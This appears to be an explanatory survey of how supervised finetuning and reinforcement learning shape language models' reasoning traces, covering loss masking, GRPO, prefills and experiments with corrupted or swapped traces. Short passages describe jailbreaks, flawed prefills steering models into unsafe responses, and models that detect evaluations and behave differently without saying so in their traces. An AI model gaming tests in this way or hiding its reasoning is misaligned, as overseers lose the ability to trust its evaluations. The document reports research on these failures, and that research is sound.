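# Changing how AI models reason through training, and what makes the result robust

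## How a reasoning model is finetuned and where training can change its reasoning

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and picks the next token using those probabilities. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. Finetuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small amount of material, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. The same finetuning run can make a model better at mathematics and worse at refusing harmful requests, so it matters which part of the process shapes the reasoning and how.

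Given the prompt "Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?", a reasoning model might write the trace "Twelve pens at £2 each is £24. Wait, £2 buys three pens. Twelve pens make four sets of three, and four times £2 is £8", and then the answer "£8". The Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the model put the trace inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, so that software can tell them apart. At one point in DeepSeek's training run, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when it went back over its own steps.

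The trace affects the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. When the model writes "£8", its input already includes the four sets of three. But the trace doesn't record all of the model's computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 leading models meaningless filler, such as lists of animals, in place of any reasoning. Many of the models answered more accurately than they did without filler, by up to 13 percentage points. So a developer who changes the text of a trace changes an important input to the answer, but may leave other computation unchanged.

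### Supervised finetuning and the choice of tokens

In supervised finetuning (SFT) the developer supplies a prompt $x$ and a target output $y$, here a trace followed by an answer, and training makes that output more probable. Writing $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the target and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, the loss to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

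When every $m_t$ is 1, the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the target tokens. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest on target tokens the model was unlikely to write. The factor $m_t$ is a mask that the developer sets to 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for tokens that serve only as context. This choice determines whether the model learns to write the trace, the answer or both.

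Reasoning models are usually finetuned on both the reasoning traces and the final responses. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model without prior instruction training, using 20,480 mathematics examples. They also trained it on the same examples without the traces, leaving only a step-by-step summary and the answer. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the model scored 14.7% before this finetuning, 66.0% after training with the traces, and 17.0% after training without them.

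Masking part of the output from the loss allows finer control. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains on examples in which a wrong first attempt precedes a critique and a revision. The wrong attempt gets $m_t = 0$ and the rest gets $m_t = 1$, so the model is trained to correct the error but not to produce it. In *Why2Speak* (2026), where the model must decide whether to intervene, the mask covers the whole trace, so only the final decision contributes to the loss. The method uses only traces that the model wrote before any supervision and that led it to the right decision, because a trace written with the correct answer in view would be an after-the-fact justification.

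The mask matters most when the training data contains no traces, as is common in ordinary finetuning datasets. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, finetuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers came with explanations but no separate trace. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing any usable traces on chemistry, but their chemistry accuracy kept rising, to between 50% and 57%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The problem also appeared in school mathematics, where Qwen3-8B, in its default format, produced a complete trace for only 60% of problems. Its accuracy there was 80% overall and 98% on the problems with a complete trace, which suggests that the model could still reason well but had become less likely to start reasoning.

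This happens partly because, if the target contains an empty trace and the loss includes it, the model lowers its loss by writing nothing. When Twist and colleagues masked the empty trace from the loss, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept most of their traces on mathematics and code and many more of them on chemistry. Olmo-3-7B still produced incomplete traces under every remedy, including training on traces from a stronger model, after which only 22% of its traces on school mathematics were complete. Masking takes little effort and often works, but a developer has to check it on each model.

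### Reinforcement learning with groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no target text. The model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for DeepSeek-R1, with 16 attempts per question. For each question the model writes $G$ attempts, which receive rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

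$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the pens question and answers £8, £24, £24 and £8. The grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each wrong attempt about −0.58, so a rare success has more weight than a common one. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group adds nothing to the update, even when every attempt in it was wrong.

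GRPO then updates the model in much the same way as SFT. *DeepSeekMath* describes both methods as one kind of update, in which training pushes up the log-probability of each token in proportion to a coefficient. In SFT the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO the text comes from the model and the coefficient is essentially the advantage. A negative advantage therefore pushes down the probabilities of the attempt's tokens. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how much one batch can change a token's probability, and it usually penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

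When the grader checks only the final answer, every token in the attempt receives the same advantage. A reward for "£8" therefore also makes the sentence about four sets of three more likely. In the same way, training would make a bad step more likely if the attempt reached £8 by luck, and a good step less likely if the attempt went wrong at the end. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as RL's main weakness, because the model is trained on whether an attempt failed but not on where it failed.

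Even so, a reward on the outcome can substantially reshape reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* rewarded its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only for answering correctly and using the right format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for any of these.

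### On-policy data

The attempts in RL are on-policy data, which means text that the model in training wrote itself or text close to what it would write. Text from a human or another model is off-policy. SFT usually uses off-policy text, but a developer can make it on-policy by having the model write many traces, keeping those with correct answers and finetuning on them.

Thinking Machines give one reason why the origin of the text matters even if the text is good. A student model that imitates a teacher is trained only on situations the teacher reaches. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a position its training never covered, and further mistakes follow. A long trace has many points where this can happen.

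A second reason concerns what the model loses on other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured how their performance changed on others, including two safety tests. SFT on a larger model's answers to general-knowledge questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on the other tasks by 38.5 points on average. GRPO raised the score on the same task by 14.6 points with no loss on the others.

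GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so Chen and colleagues removed the differences in turn. Dropping the KL penalty changed little, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. With a simpler RL algorithm that lacked the group advantage, models learned less but forgot about as little as with GRPO. That left the on-policy data as the main explanation. Models trained with SFT also forgot far less when they wrote new training text at the start of each pass through the data. Text that the original model had written before training was not enough, so data can be more or less on-policy, and it becomes less so as the model changes. These results are about keeping old abilities, so they don't settle the popular claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises, which is about gaining new ones.

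### Context distillation and prefill

The prompt used in training can also differ from the one the model saw when it wrote the trace. A developer might add "check what the price refers to before you calculate" to the pens question, collect the more careful traces that result, then delete the instruction and finetune on the original question and those traces. Generating responses under one prompt and training on them under another, usually with the instructions removed, is called context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed it to save computation and space, because a long prompt takes up part of the limited text a model can process at once. Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for teaching a model to reason from written safety rules, uses the same step.

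In the general form of context distillation, a teacher receives the context $c$ and the prompt $x$, a student receives only $x$, and training reduces the divergence between their next-token probabilities. Teacher and student can be the same model. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) distinguishes an off-policy variant, in which the teacher generates the text with the context, from an on-policy variant, in which the student generates the text without the context and the teacher's probabilities correct the student token by token.

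Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy distillation in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. On medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.4% without a prompt optimised for the task and 66.4% with it. After distillation, the model scored higher without the prompt, reaching 71.0% with the off-policy method and 76.3% with the on-policy method. On a safety-classification task, though, the same model scored slightly higher after off-policy distillation (83.3%) than after on-policy distillation (83.1%).

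A prefill is text placed at the start of a model's reasoning trace, from which the model must continue. If the prefill contains an error, the model can either notice it or build on it. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly prefills steer a model, using 313 harmful requests and a judge that rated each final response as safe or unsafe. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses to 72.2% of the requests, but only 35.1% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of a much weaker model's trace. Good prefills also had an effect. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 35.9% safe responses to 63.6% when it continued from the larger model's reasoning.

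A developer can use prefills in training as well as in tests. When Peng and colleagues train with prefills, they compute the update only over the tokens after the prefill, so that the model learns to respond to the flawed opening rather than to produce it. Others mask a wrong first attempt for the same reason.

### Four points of intervention

A developer can thus change the text of the traces, the prompt around them, the opening from which the model continues, or the reward. These changes can be combined. For example, Peng and colleagues pair flawed openings with a reward that depends on the final response. The reward can also depend on the trace. In the later stages of DeepSeek-R1's training, one reward term was the share of words in the intended language, which made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance. The harmlessness grader also evaluated the trace, but DeepSeek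 limited the helpfulness grader to the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning. A developer can also edit reasoning without any training, by inserting or replacing sentences while the model is writing.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers use the word "robust" for at least three properties of a finetuned model, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

One measure of robustness is performance on new tasks. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it is tested or used in. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses situations unlike the training data. For example, Ren and colleagues train on mathematics and test on code and science.

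Another kind of robustness is resistance to adversarial input. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that it learned to refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills. A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero, so a useful evaluation also measures overrefusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Resistance to adversarial input can fall while performance on new tasks rises. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, training on mathematical traces improved reasoning in other fields but weakened safety.

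The remaining property is good behaviour that does not depend on the model recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, starts from the assumption behind every safety benchmark that behaviour under test is a fair guide to behaviour in use. If a model can detect the test and adjusts to it, a low attack success rate may hold only in the test. Reading the traces for remarks about being tested can miss this, because a model may represent internally that it is being tested without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures internal representation and written remarks separately in six open models, along with the effect on their output. It also follows the Olmo 3 models through successive stages of training.

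## Training on altered reasoning traces

A model finetuned on reasoning traces learns to reproduce everything in them, including the facts, the arithmetic, the order of the steps and the phrasing. To find out which of these improves its answers, researchers damage one of them, train a model on the damaged traces and measure its accuracy. They include the damaged parts in the training loss, so the model learns to write those too.

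These experiments separate three features of a trace. Content is what each step states, which may be false or irrelevant to the problem. Structure is how the steps follow from one another, including any backtracking to fix errors. Closeness to the model's own distribution is how probable the text is under the model before training. A fluent trace full of false arithmetic can be much closer to that distribution than a mathematician's terse, correct solution.

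### Wrong digits and broken order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, all of which led to correct answers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not write long traces before this training. Its average score on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. The researchers then made several altered versions of the data and trained the original model on each one.

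To change the content, they used traces that led to wrong answers, replaced digits with random ones, or removed words such as "wait". To change the structure, they had another model split each trace into steps, with a new step at each backtrack, self-check or change of direction. They then deleted steps, replaced them with steps from other problems, or shuffled them. They left the written solution that follows the trace intact.

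The table below shows how each change alters a trace for the question about twelve pens at £2 for three. The last three rows show changes from later studies.

| Alteration | Resulting trace |
|---|---|
| None | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. Wait, £2 buys 3 pens. 12 pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 × £2 = £8. |
| Wrong answer | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. Wait, £2 buys 3 pens. 12 pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 × £2 = £6. |
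| Half the digits random | 17 pens at £2 each cost £94. Wait, £5 buys 3 pens. 10 pens make 4 sets of 8, and 6 × £2 = £1. |
| Keyword removed | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. £2 buys 3 pens. 12 pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 × £2 = £8. |
| Step deleted | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. 12 pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 × £2 = £8. |
| Step inserted from another problem | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. Alternatively, use the fact that the triangle's angles add up to 180°. 12 pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 × £2 = £8. |
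| Steps shuffled | Wait, £2 buys 3 pens. 12 pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 × £2 = £8. 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. |
| Opening tokens scrambled | £ each 24 12 . at cost £ pens 2 Wait, £2 buys 3 pens. 12 pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 × £2 = £8. |
| Whole trace swapped | The train covers 60 km in an hour. In 3 hours it covers 3 × 60 = 180 km. |
| Filler | . . . . . . . . . . . . |

Training on traces with 70% of the digits replaced by random ones gave an average accuracy of 62.0%, only 4.3 points below training on correct traces. When all the digits were replaced, accuracy fell to 2.7%.

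The SFT loss may explain why the collapse is so sudden. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (the untouched 30%, plus a tenth of the rest by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. Training therefore still makes the right digit the most probable one. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the model learns to write numbers at random. If this explanation is right, the model tolerates scattered, unpredictable errors, but that doesn't mean the content of the traces is unimportant.

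Training on correct traces had added 9.6 points, so the 4.3-point loss from corrupting 70% of the digits removed nearly half of the benefit. Using traces with wrong answers (63.1%) or traces without the keywords (63.0%) removed about a third of it in each case. These small differences are noisy, however. Removing a fifth of the keywords did slightly more harm than removing all of them, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single one changes the four-test average by 0.8 points.

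Damaging the structure had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell to 56.1% with all steps shuffled, 49.5% with all steps deleted, and 44.5% with every step replaced by one from another problem, which is 12 points worse than with no finetuning. After training on shuffled steps, the model still wrote long responses full of apparent self-correction, but more than 92% of them opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

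Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Their results support a weaker claim. When they made structural changes to only a third of the steps, accuracy stayed between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as with damaged content. Replacing steps also changes the content, since it can put a remark about triangles into a problem about the price of pens. Shuffling, which changes only the order, lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while replacement lowered it by 21.8, so irrelevant content may account for part of the harm from replacement.

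### Traces that belong to another problem

Swapping whole traces between problems is a cleaner test, because each trace remains coherent but has nothing to do with its question. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 380 million parameters, starting from random weights, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

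$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Each line of the trace records a cell that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes exploring, so a program can replay the trace and check every step. In the swapped dataset, each maze kept its correct path but received the trace of a different maze.

The researchers trained on two kinds of maze, one with branching corridors and no loops, the other with walls placed at random. They tested on several kinds, including cave-like mazes with open chambers. They also finetuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, on 50,000 of the corridor mazes, with the search written out in English. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved.

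| Model and training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, corridors | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| From scratch, corridors | Cave-like | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| From scratch, random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| From scratch, random walls | Cave-like | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Pretrained, corridors | Same kind | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
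| Pretrained, corridors | Longer corridors, fewer branches | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Pretrained, corridors | Cave-like | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

Models trained from scratch on swapped traces did about as well on corridor mazes as those trained on correct traces, and much better on cave-like mazes. None of the traces these models wrote was a valid search of the maze they were given. A second training run with random walls gave a similar result on cave-like mazes, with 87.8% for swapped traces and 66.3% for correct ones.

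Training on a mix of the two kinds of trace worked worse than training on either alone. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when some of the traces were swapped and recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than meaning.

Another possible reason is that a correct search trace is hard to write, and a model that has learned to write a generic search has fewer ways to go wrong before it reaches the answer. Across all test mazes, 36% of the traces from the corridor model trained on correct searches contained a line that the checker could not parse, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart. With random walls, the figures were 31% and 4%.

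Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results for the pretrained model as largely consistent with the others, but the ranking reversed on unfamiliar mazes. Correct traces beat swapped ones by 23 points on the longer corridors and by 15 on the cave-like mazes. Swapped traces also did slightly worse than no traces on corridor mazes and much worse on cave-like ones. As the researchers point out, the pretrained model may have encountered maze problems before, so it may have had less to learn from the traces.

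### Problems that need more steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) applied the same swap to arithmetic in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems from a generator called iGSM. Each problem defines some quantities in terms of others, in random order, and asks for one of them. A correct trace computes the necessary quantities one at a time, each after the ones it depends on, and a program can check every step. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

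The training problems needed at most 15 operations. The model trained on correct traces answered 98.8% of new 15-operation problems correctly, 83.3% of those with 20 operations, and 58.0% of those with 23. The model trained on swapped traces scored 19.9% at 15 operations and 17.4% at 23, close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. A model trained without traces scored slightly higher, at 24.7% and 17.7%.

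An average over the whole training range would have hidden most of this. The swapped-trace model answered 82% of the problems in that range correctly, because many of them were short. It solved every problem with four operations but only 37% of those with ten. Short problems apparently don't require a written trace, so they can't be used to test whether its content matters.

The researchers also scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest in order. When they scrambled the first 10% of sentences (21% of the tokens), accuracy matched that of the model with clean traces at every difficulty level, although no trace passed the checker. When they scrambled the first 30%, accuracy was 75% at 15 operations and 44% at 20, still far above that of the model without traces. Text that a human could not follow as an argument can therefore help a model if it keeps the names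 and values of the right problem.

Valid traces can also differ in which calculations they include. A model trained on traces that included every quantity in the problem, needed or not, also calculated every quantity. It was less accurate than the clean-trace model at 15 operations (86.5%), but at 23 operations it scored 68.7%, compared with 58.0% for the clean-trace model. That gain may be due to chance, because two runs of the clean recipe differed by about ten points at 23 operations.

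Training on correct traces did not guarantee that the model's own traces would be correct. The share of the clean model's correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. In one case, the model multiplied by the wrong quantity but still got the right answer because the other factor was zero. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no error in format or arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the mistake.

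The gain from traces might also come from the extra tokens alone, since filler helped many of the large models that Baherwani and colleagues tested. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) tested this explanation on models of about one million parameters, using strings of nested brackets. In one task, the model must give the opening brackets on the path to the deepest pair. For `((){()})`, the trace removes the shallow `()`, leaving `({()})`, and the answer is `({(`.

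The researchers trained the models on some nesting depths and tested them on others. When the middle depths were held out, accuracy was 80.5% without traces, 98.0% with them, and 4.3% with dots in place of their content. On the second task, finding the largest group of innermost brackets, dots also did worse than no trace in every comparison. This rules out extra tokens as the source of the gain. But since dots did worse than no trace, they must have created a difficulty of their own, so the drop from 98.0% to 4.3% overstates how much the content contributes to accuracy.

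The traces had a weakness too. When the researchers held out the shallowest strings, accuracy on the deepest-path task was 21.6% with traces and 39.6% without. A shallow string has more branches to remove than a deeper one of the same length, so its trace needs many more steps than any trace in training.

### Wrong answers in a familiar style

A correct solution can be hard for a model to learn from because it is unlike anything the model would write. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared human-written solutions, all correct, with traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT. They divided the model's traces by whether the final answer was right or wrong, then finetuned smaller models on each set. The table shows the best accuracy Gemma-2-2B reached, in per cent. Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, had no human solutions.

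| Task | Human solutions | Model traces, wrong answers | Model traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |

Models trained on traces that all ended in wrong answers outperformed models trained on correct human solutions on every task that had both kinds of data. The advantage on MATH is small and appears only when comparing best results. On average, Llama 3.1 8B scored 15% on MATH with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human solutions. The gains on GSM8K are more convincing, at 11 points for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama 3.1 8B.

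One explanation is that the model traces are closer than the human solutions to the finetuned model's own distribution. At the start of finetuning on MATH, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on both sets of model traces. To test this explanation, Chandra and colleagues had the 27B model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma-2-9B, the paraphrases led to higher accuracy than even the model's own correct traces. However, paraphrasing reduced perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, only from 4.00 to 3.87, so it may have helped in other ways, for example by spelling out the steps more fully.

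The other explanation is that a wrong answer can follow mostly sound reasoning. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from the 27B model and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten traces with right answers, four were seriously flawed. In one of these, the model was counting possible course choices and reached the correct total of nine by luck, after counting the same three choices three times.

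To separate the two explanations, they asked the 27B model for solutions that were wrong throughout. One solution, to a question about lemonade, multiplied by the square root of the number of lemons. The small model's starting loss on these traces was 0.59, so they were about as close to its distribution as the good ones. But after training on them, it scored only 8% on MATH, less than half its score after training on human solutions. When a quarter of the traces were of this kind and the rest had right answers, it scored 18%. Closeness makes good reasoning easier to learn, but it doesn't compensate for reasoning that is bad throughout. The Countdown results also support this, since both sets of traces came from the same model and those with right answers more than doubled the score.

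### Reinforcement learning after damaged traces

Developers often use SFT to prepare a model for RL, so damage done in the first stage may not last through the second. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using GSM8K and OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter base model. They sorted the errors in the model's wrong attempts into six types, such as using the wrong operator or skipping a step, and wrote a program that inserts one error into a correct trace and recalculates everything after it. They produced 361 versions of the training data by varying the error's type and position, the share of damaged traces, and whether the trace or the answer was wrong.

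A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. After SFT alone, accuracy was 43.6% with correct traces and averaged 13.8% when every training example was damaged. Correct traces followed by wrong answers did the most harm. After GRPO on the same problems, with correct answers rewarded, accuracy was about 60% whatever share of the traces had been damaged. The worst version finished 1.8 points below the one trained on undamaged data. Across all versions, accuracy before GRPO had almost no correlation with accuracy after it.

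Some SFT still helped, but the traces needed very little reasoning. GRPO without SFT reached 35.0%. When SFT on eight traces of sums such as 655 + 115, each with a wrong result, came first, the final score was 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after SFT on the full set of correct GSM8K traces. Eight traces with correct sums led to 60.9%. Training on wrong sums is unlikely to help more than training on correct ones, so differences of this size between single settings may be partly chance.

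Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the form of a response and RL teaches the reasoning. Their scoring probably overstates the importance of form, because an answer counts only if it appears after a particular marker, and the model trained with GRPO alone wrote poorly formatted traces. With 32 attempts per problem, that model reached 80.1%, and the gain from adding SFT shrank to less than ten points.

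Measuring final answers is also not enough to justify the word "unlearns", because rewarding correct answers can restore accuracy without repairing the reasoning that a person would read. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their maze models and checked the traces too. The corridor model with swapped traces went from solving 83.3% of mazes to 99.5%, but its traces all remained invalid. The random-wall model with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

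### How far the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Parameters | Training | Task | What the test changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 32 billion | Finetuned | Competition mathematics | New problems | Broken order removed the gain |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | 380 million | From scratch | Mazes | New layouts | Swapped traces matched or beat correct ones |
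| Valmeekam and colleagues | 8 billion | Finetuned | Mazes | New layouts | Correct traces beat swapped ones |
| Puduppully and colleagues | 124 million | From scratch | Artificial word problems | More operations | Swapped traces were no better than none |
| Valle and Reid | 1 million | From scratch | Nested brackets | New depths | Filler removed the gain |
| Chandra and colleagues | 1.5 to 9 billion | Finetuned | Mathematics, code, Countdown | New problems | Wrong-answer traces often beat human solutions |
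| Misra and colleagues | 1 billion | Finetuned, then RL | School mathematics | New problems | RL restored accuracy |

The results conflict most on swapped traces, which clearly beat having no traces only in the maze models trained from scratch. Pretraining may explain part of the difference, since the ranking changed when the researchers finetuned Qwen3-8B, but that experiment also used a tenth as many mazes and a different way of writing the search. Pretraining can't explain all of it, because the word-problem models were also trained from scratch. Model size doesn't explain it, because meaningful traces did better in both smaller and larger models.

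The kind of task is a better candidate explanation. A word problem has a single number as its answer, so a model that writes nothing useful beforehand has to do all the computation before it writes that number. The answer to a maze is a long list of moves, and the model can keep computing as it writes them. Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of familiar mazes with no trace, so it did not need the written search for those mazes.

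The kind of shift also matters. Puduppully and colleagues note that the unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, while their own harder problems needed more sequential calculations. The maze study included a test closer to theirs, with searches longer than any in training. A model trained on correct traces solved 67.8% of mazes within the training range and 16.2% of those with the longest searches. Running a swapped-trace model on the same mazes would show whether its advantage holds when the problem needs more steps.

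The studies also seem to disagree about wrong content, which lowered scores by about 3 points in Li and colleagues' study and by about 30, before RL, in Misra and colleagues'. Li and colleagues trained a model that was already good at mathematics, and their wrong-answer traces were real attempts by a strong model, probably with many sound steps. Misra and colleagues trained a much weaker model on traces that all contained the same type of error, and a model can learn an error such as always swapping plus for minus as a rule. Of the six error types, inserting a random number did the least damage, which fits this explanation. But random calculation mistakes did more damage, so predictability can't be the only thing that makes an error harmful.

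## When supervised training on reasoning carries over to new tasks

Developers often finetune on mathematics because software can check the answers, and they hope the model will also improve at code, science and other subjects. Recent work found that SFT on reasoning traces can carry over well if it runs long enough, uses good data and starts from a capable model. The popular slogan that SFT memorises while RL generalises suggests otherwise, but it is based on earlier experiments that tested a narrower claim.

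### Card games and street directions

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the current rule. In a navigation task, the model followed a route through city streets, using compass directions in training and relative ones, such as "slightly left", in the test. Other tests kept the rules but changed the city or the colour of the suits.

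The researchers first trained the model with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation. The table shows percentage scores on the changed tasks. For navigation with new directions, the score is the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

| Changed task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
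| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game in images, new suit colours | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The biggest drop is in text navigation, where the starting checkpoint already got 80.8% of steps right with relative directions and further SFT on compass directions cut that to 1.3%. The model probably kept answering with compass points, which are always wrong under the new rule. Chu and colleagues call this memorisation, which they define as writing near-exact copies of training examples. But the model also lost an ability it had before the SFT. RL on the same compass directions raised accuracy with relative directions by 11 points.

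Other details of the experiments also narrow the claim. In the RL runs, the model could answer repeatedly and got feedback from a checker after each attempt. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt in the text card game, RL improved the score with new card values by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten attempts. In the image version, SFT learned even the training rule less well than RL did, despite ten further runs with different settings, so its low score on the new rule is weak evidence about transfer.

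RL also depended on SFT. Every RL run that skipped it failed because the model rambled and the checker could not find an answer to reward. But after too much SFT, RL could not restore performance on the new rule.

### A dip, then a recovery

Ren and colleagues point out that the SFT data in these experiments contained no long reasoning traces, whereas their own data did. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to write traces for 20,480 mathematics questions and kept one trace with a correct answer for each. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs, or passes through the data, with 80 weight updates (steps) in each.

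The table shows percentage scores averaged over three runs. The code test is LiveCodeBench. The science test is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The instruction test is IFEval, which uses software to check whether a response follows the prompt's instructions.

| Step | AIME 2024 | Code | Science | Instructions | Tokens per science response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
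| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Scores outside mathematics fell sharply at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. Someone who ran only a short experiment would have missed the recovery and reasonably concluded that mathematical SFT doesn't transfer. When Ren and colleagues trained for a single epoch, as an earlier study had done, science scores rose by only 2.8 points and instruction-following scores fell by 9.9. With a learning rate (the size of each weight update) one fifth as large, science scores did not improve and code scores fell.

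Response length moved the opposite way, rising more than twentyfold on science questions within 20 steps and then shrinking. The model apparently learned to write long traces before it learned to finish them. The evaluation cut responses off at 32,768 tokens, and the average length was 23,300, so many responses probably reached the limit. Part of the dip may therefore reflect unfinished answers rather than worse reasoning.

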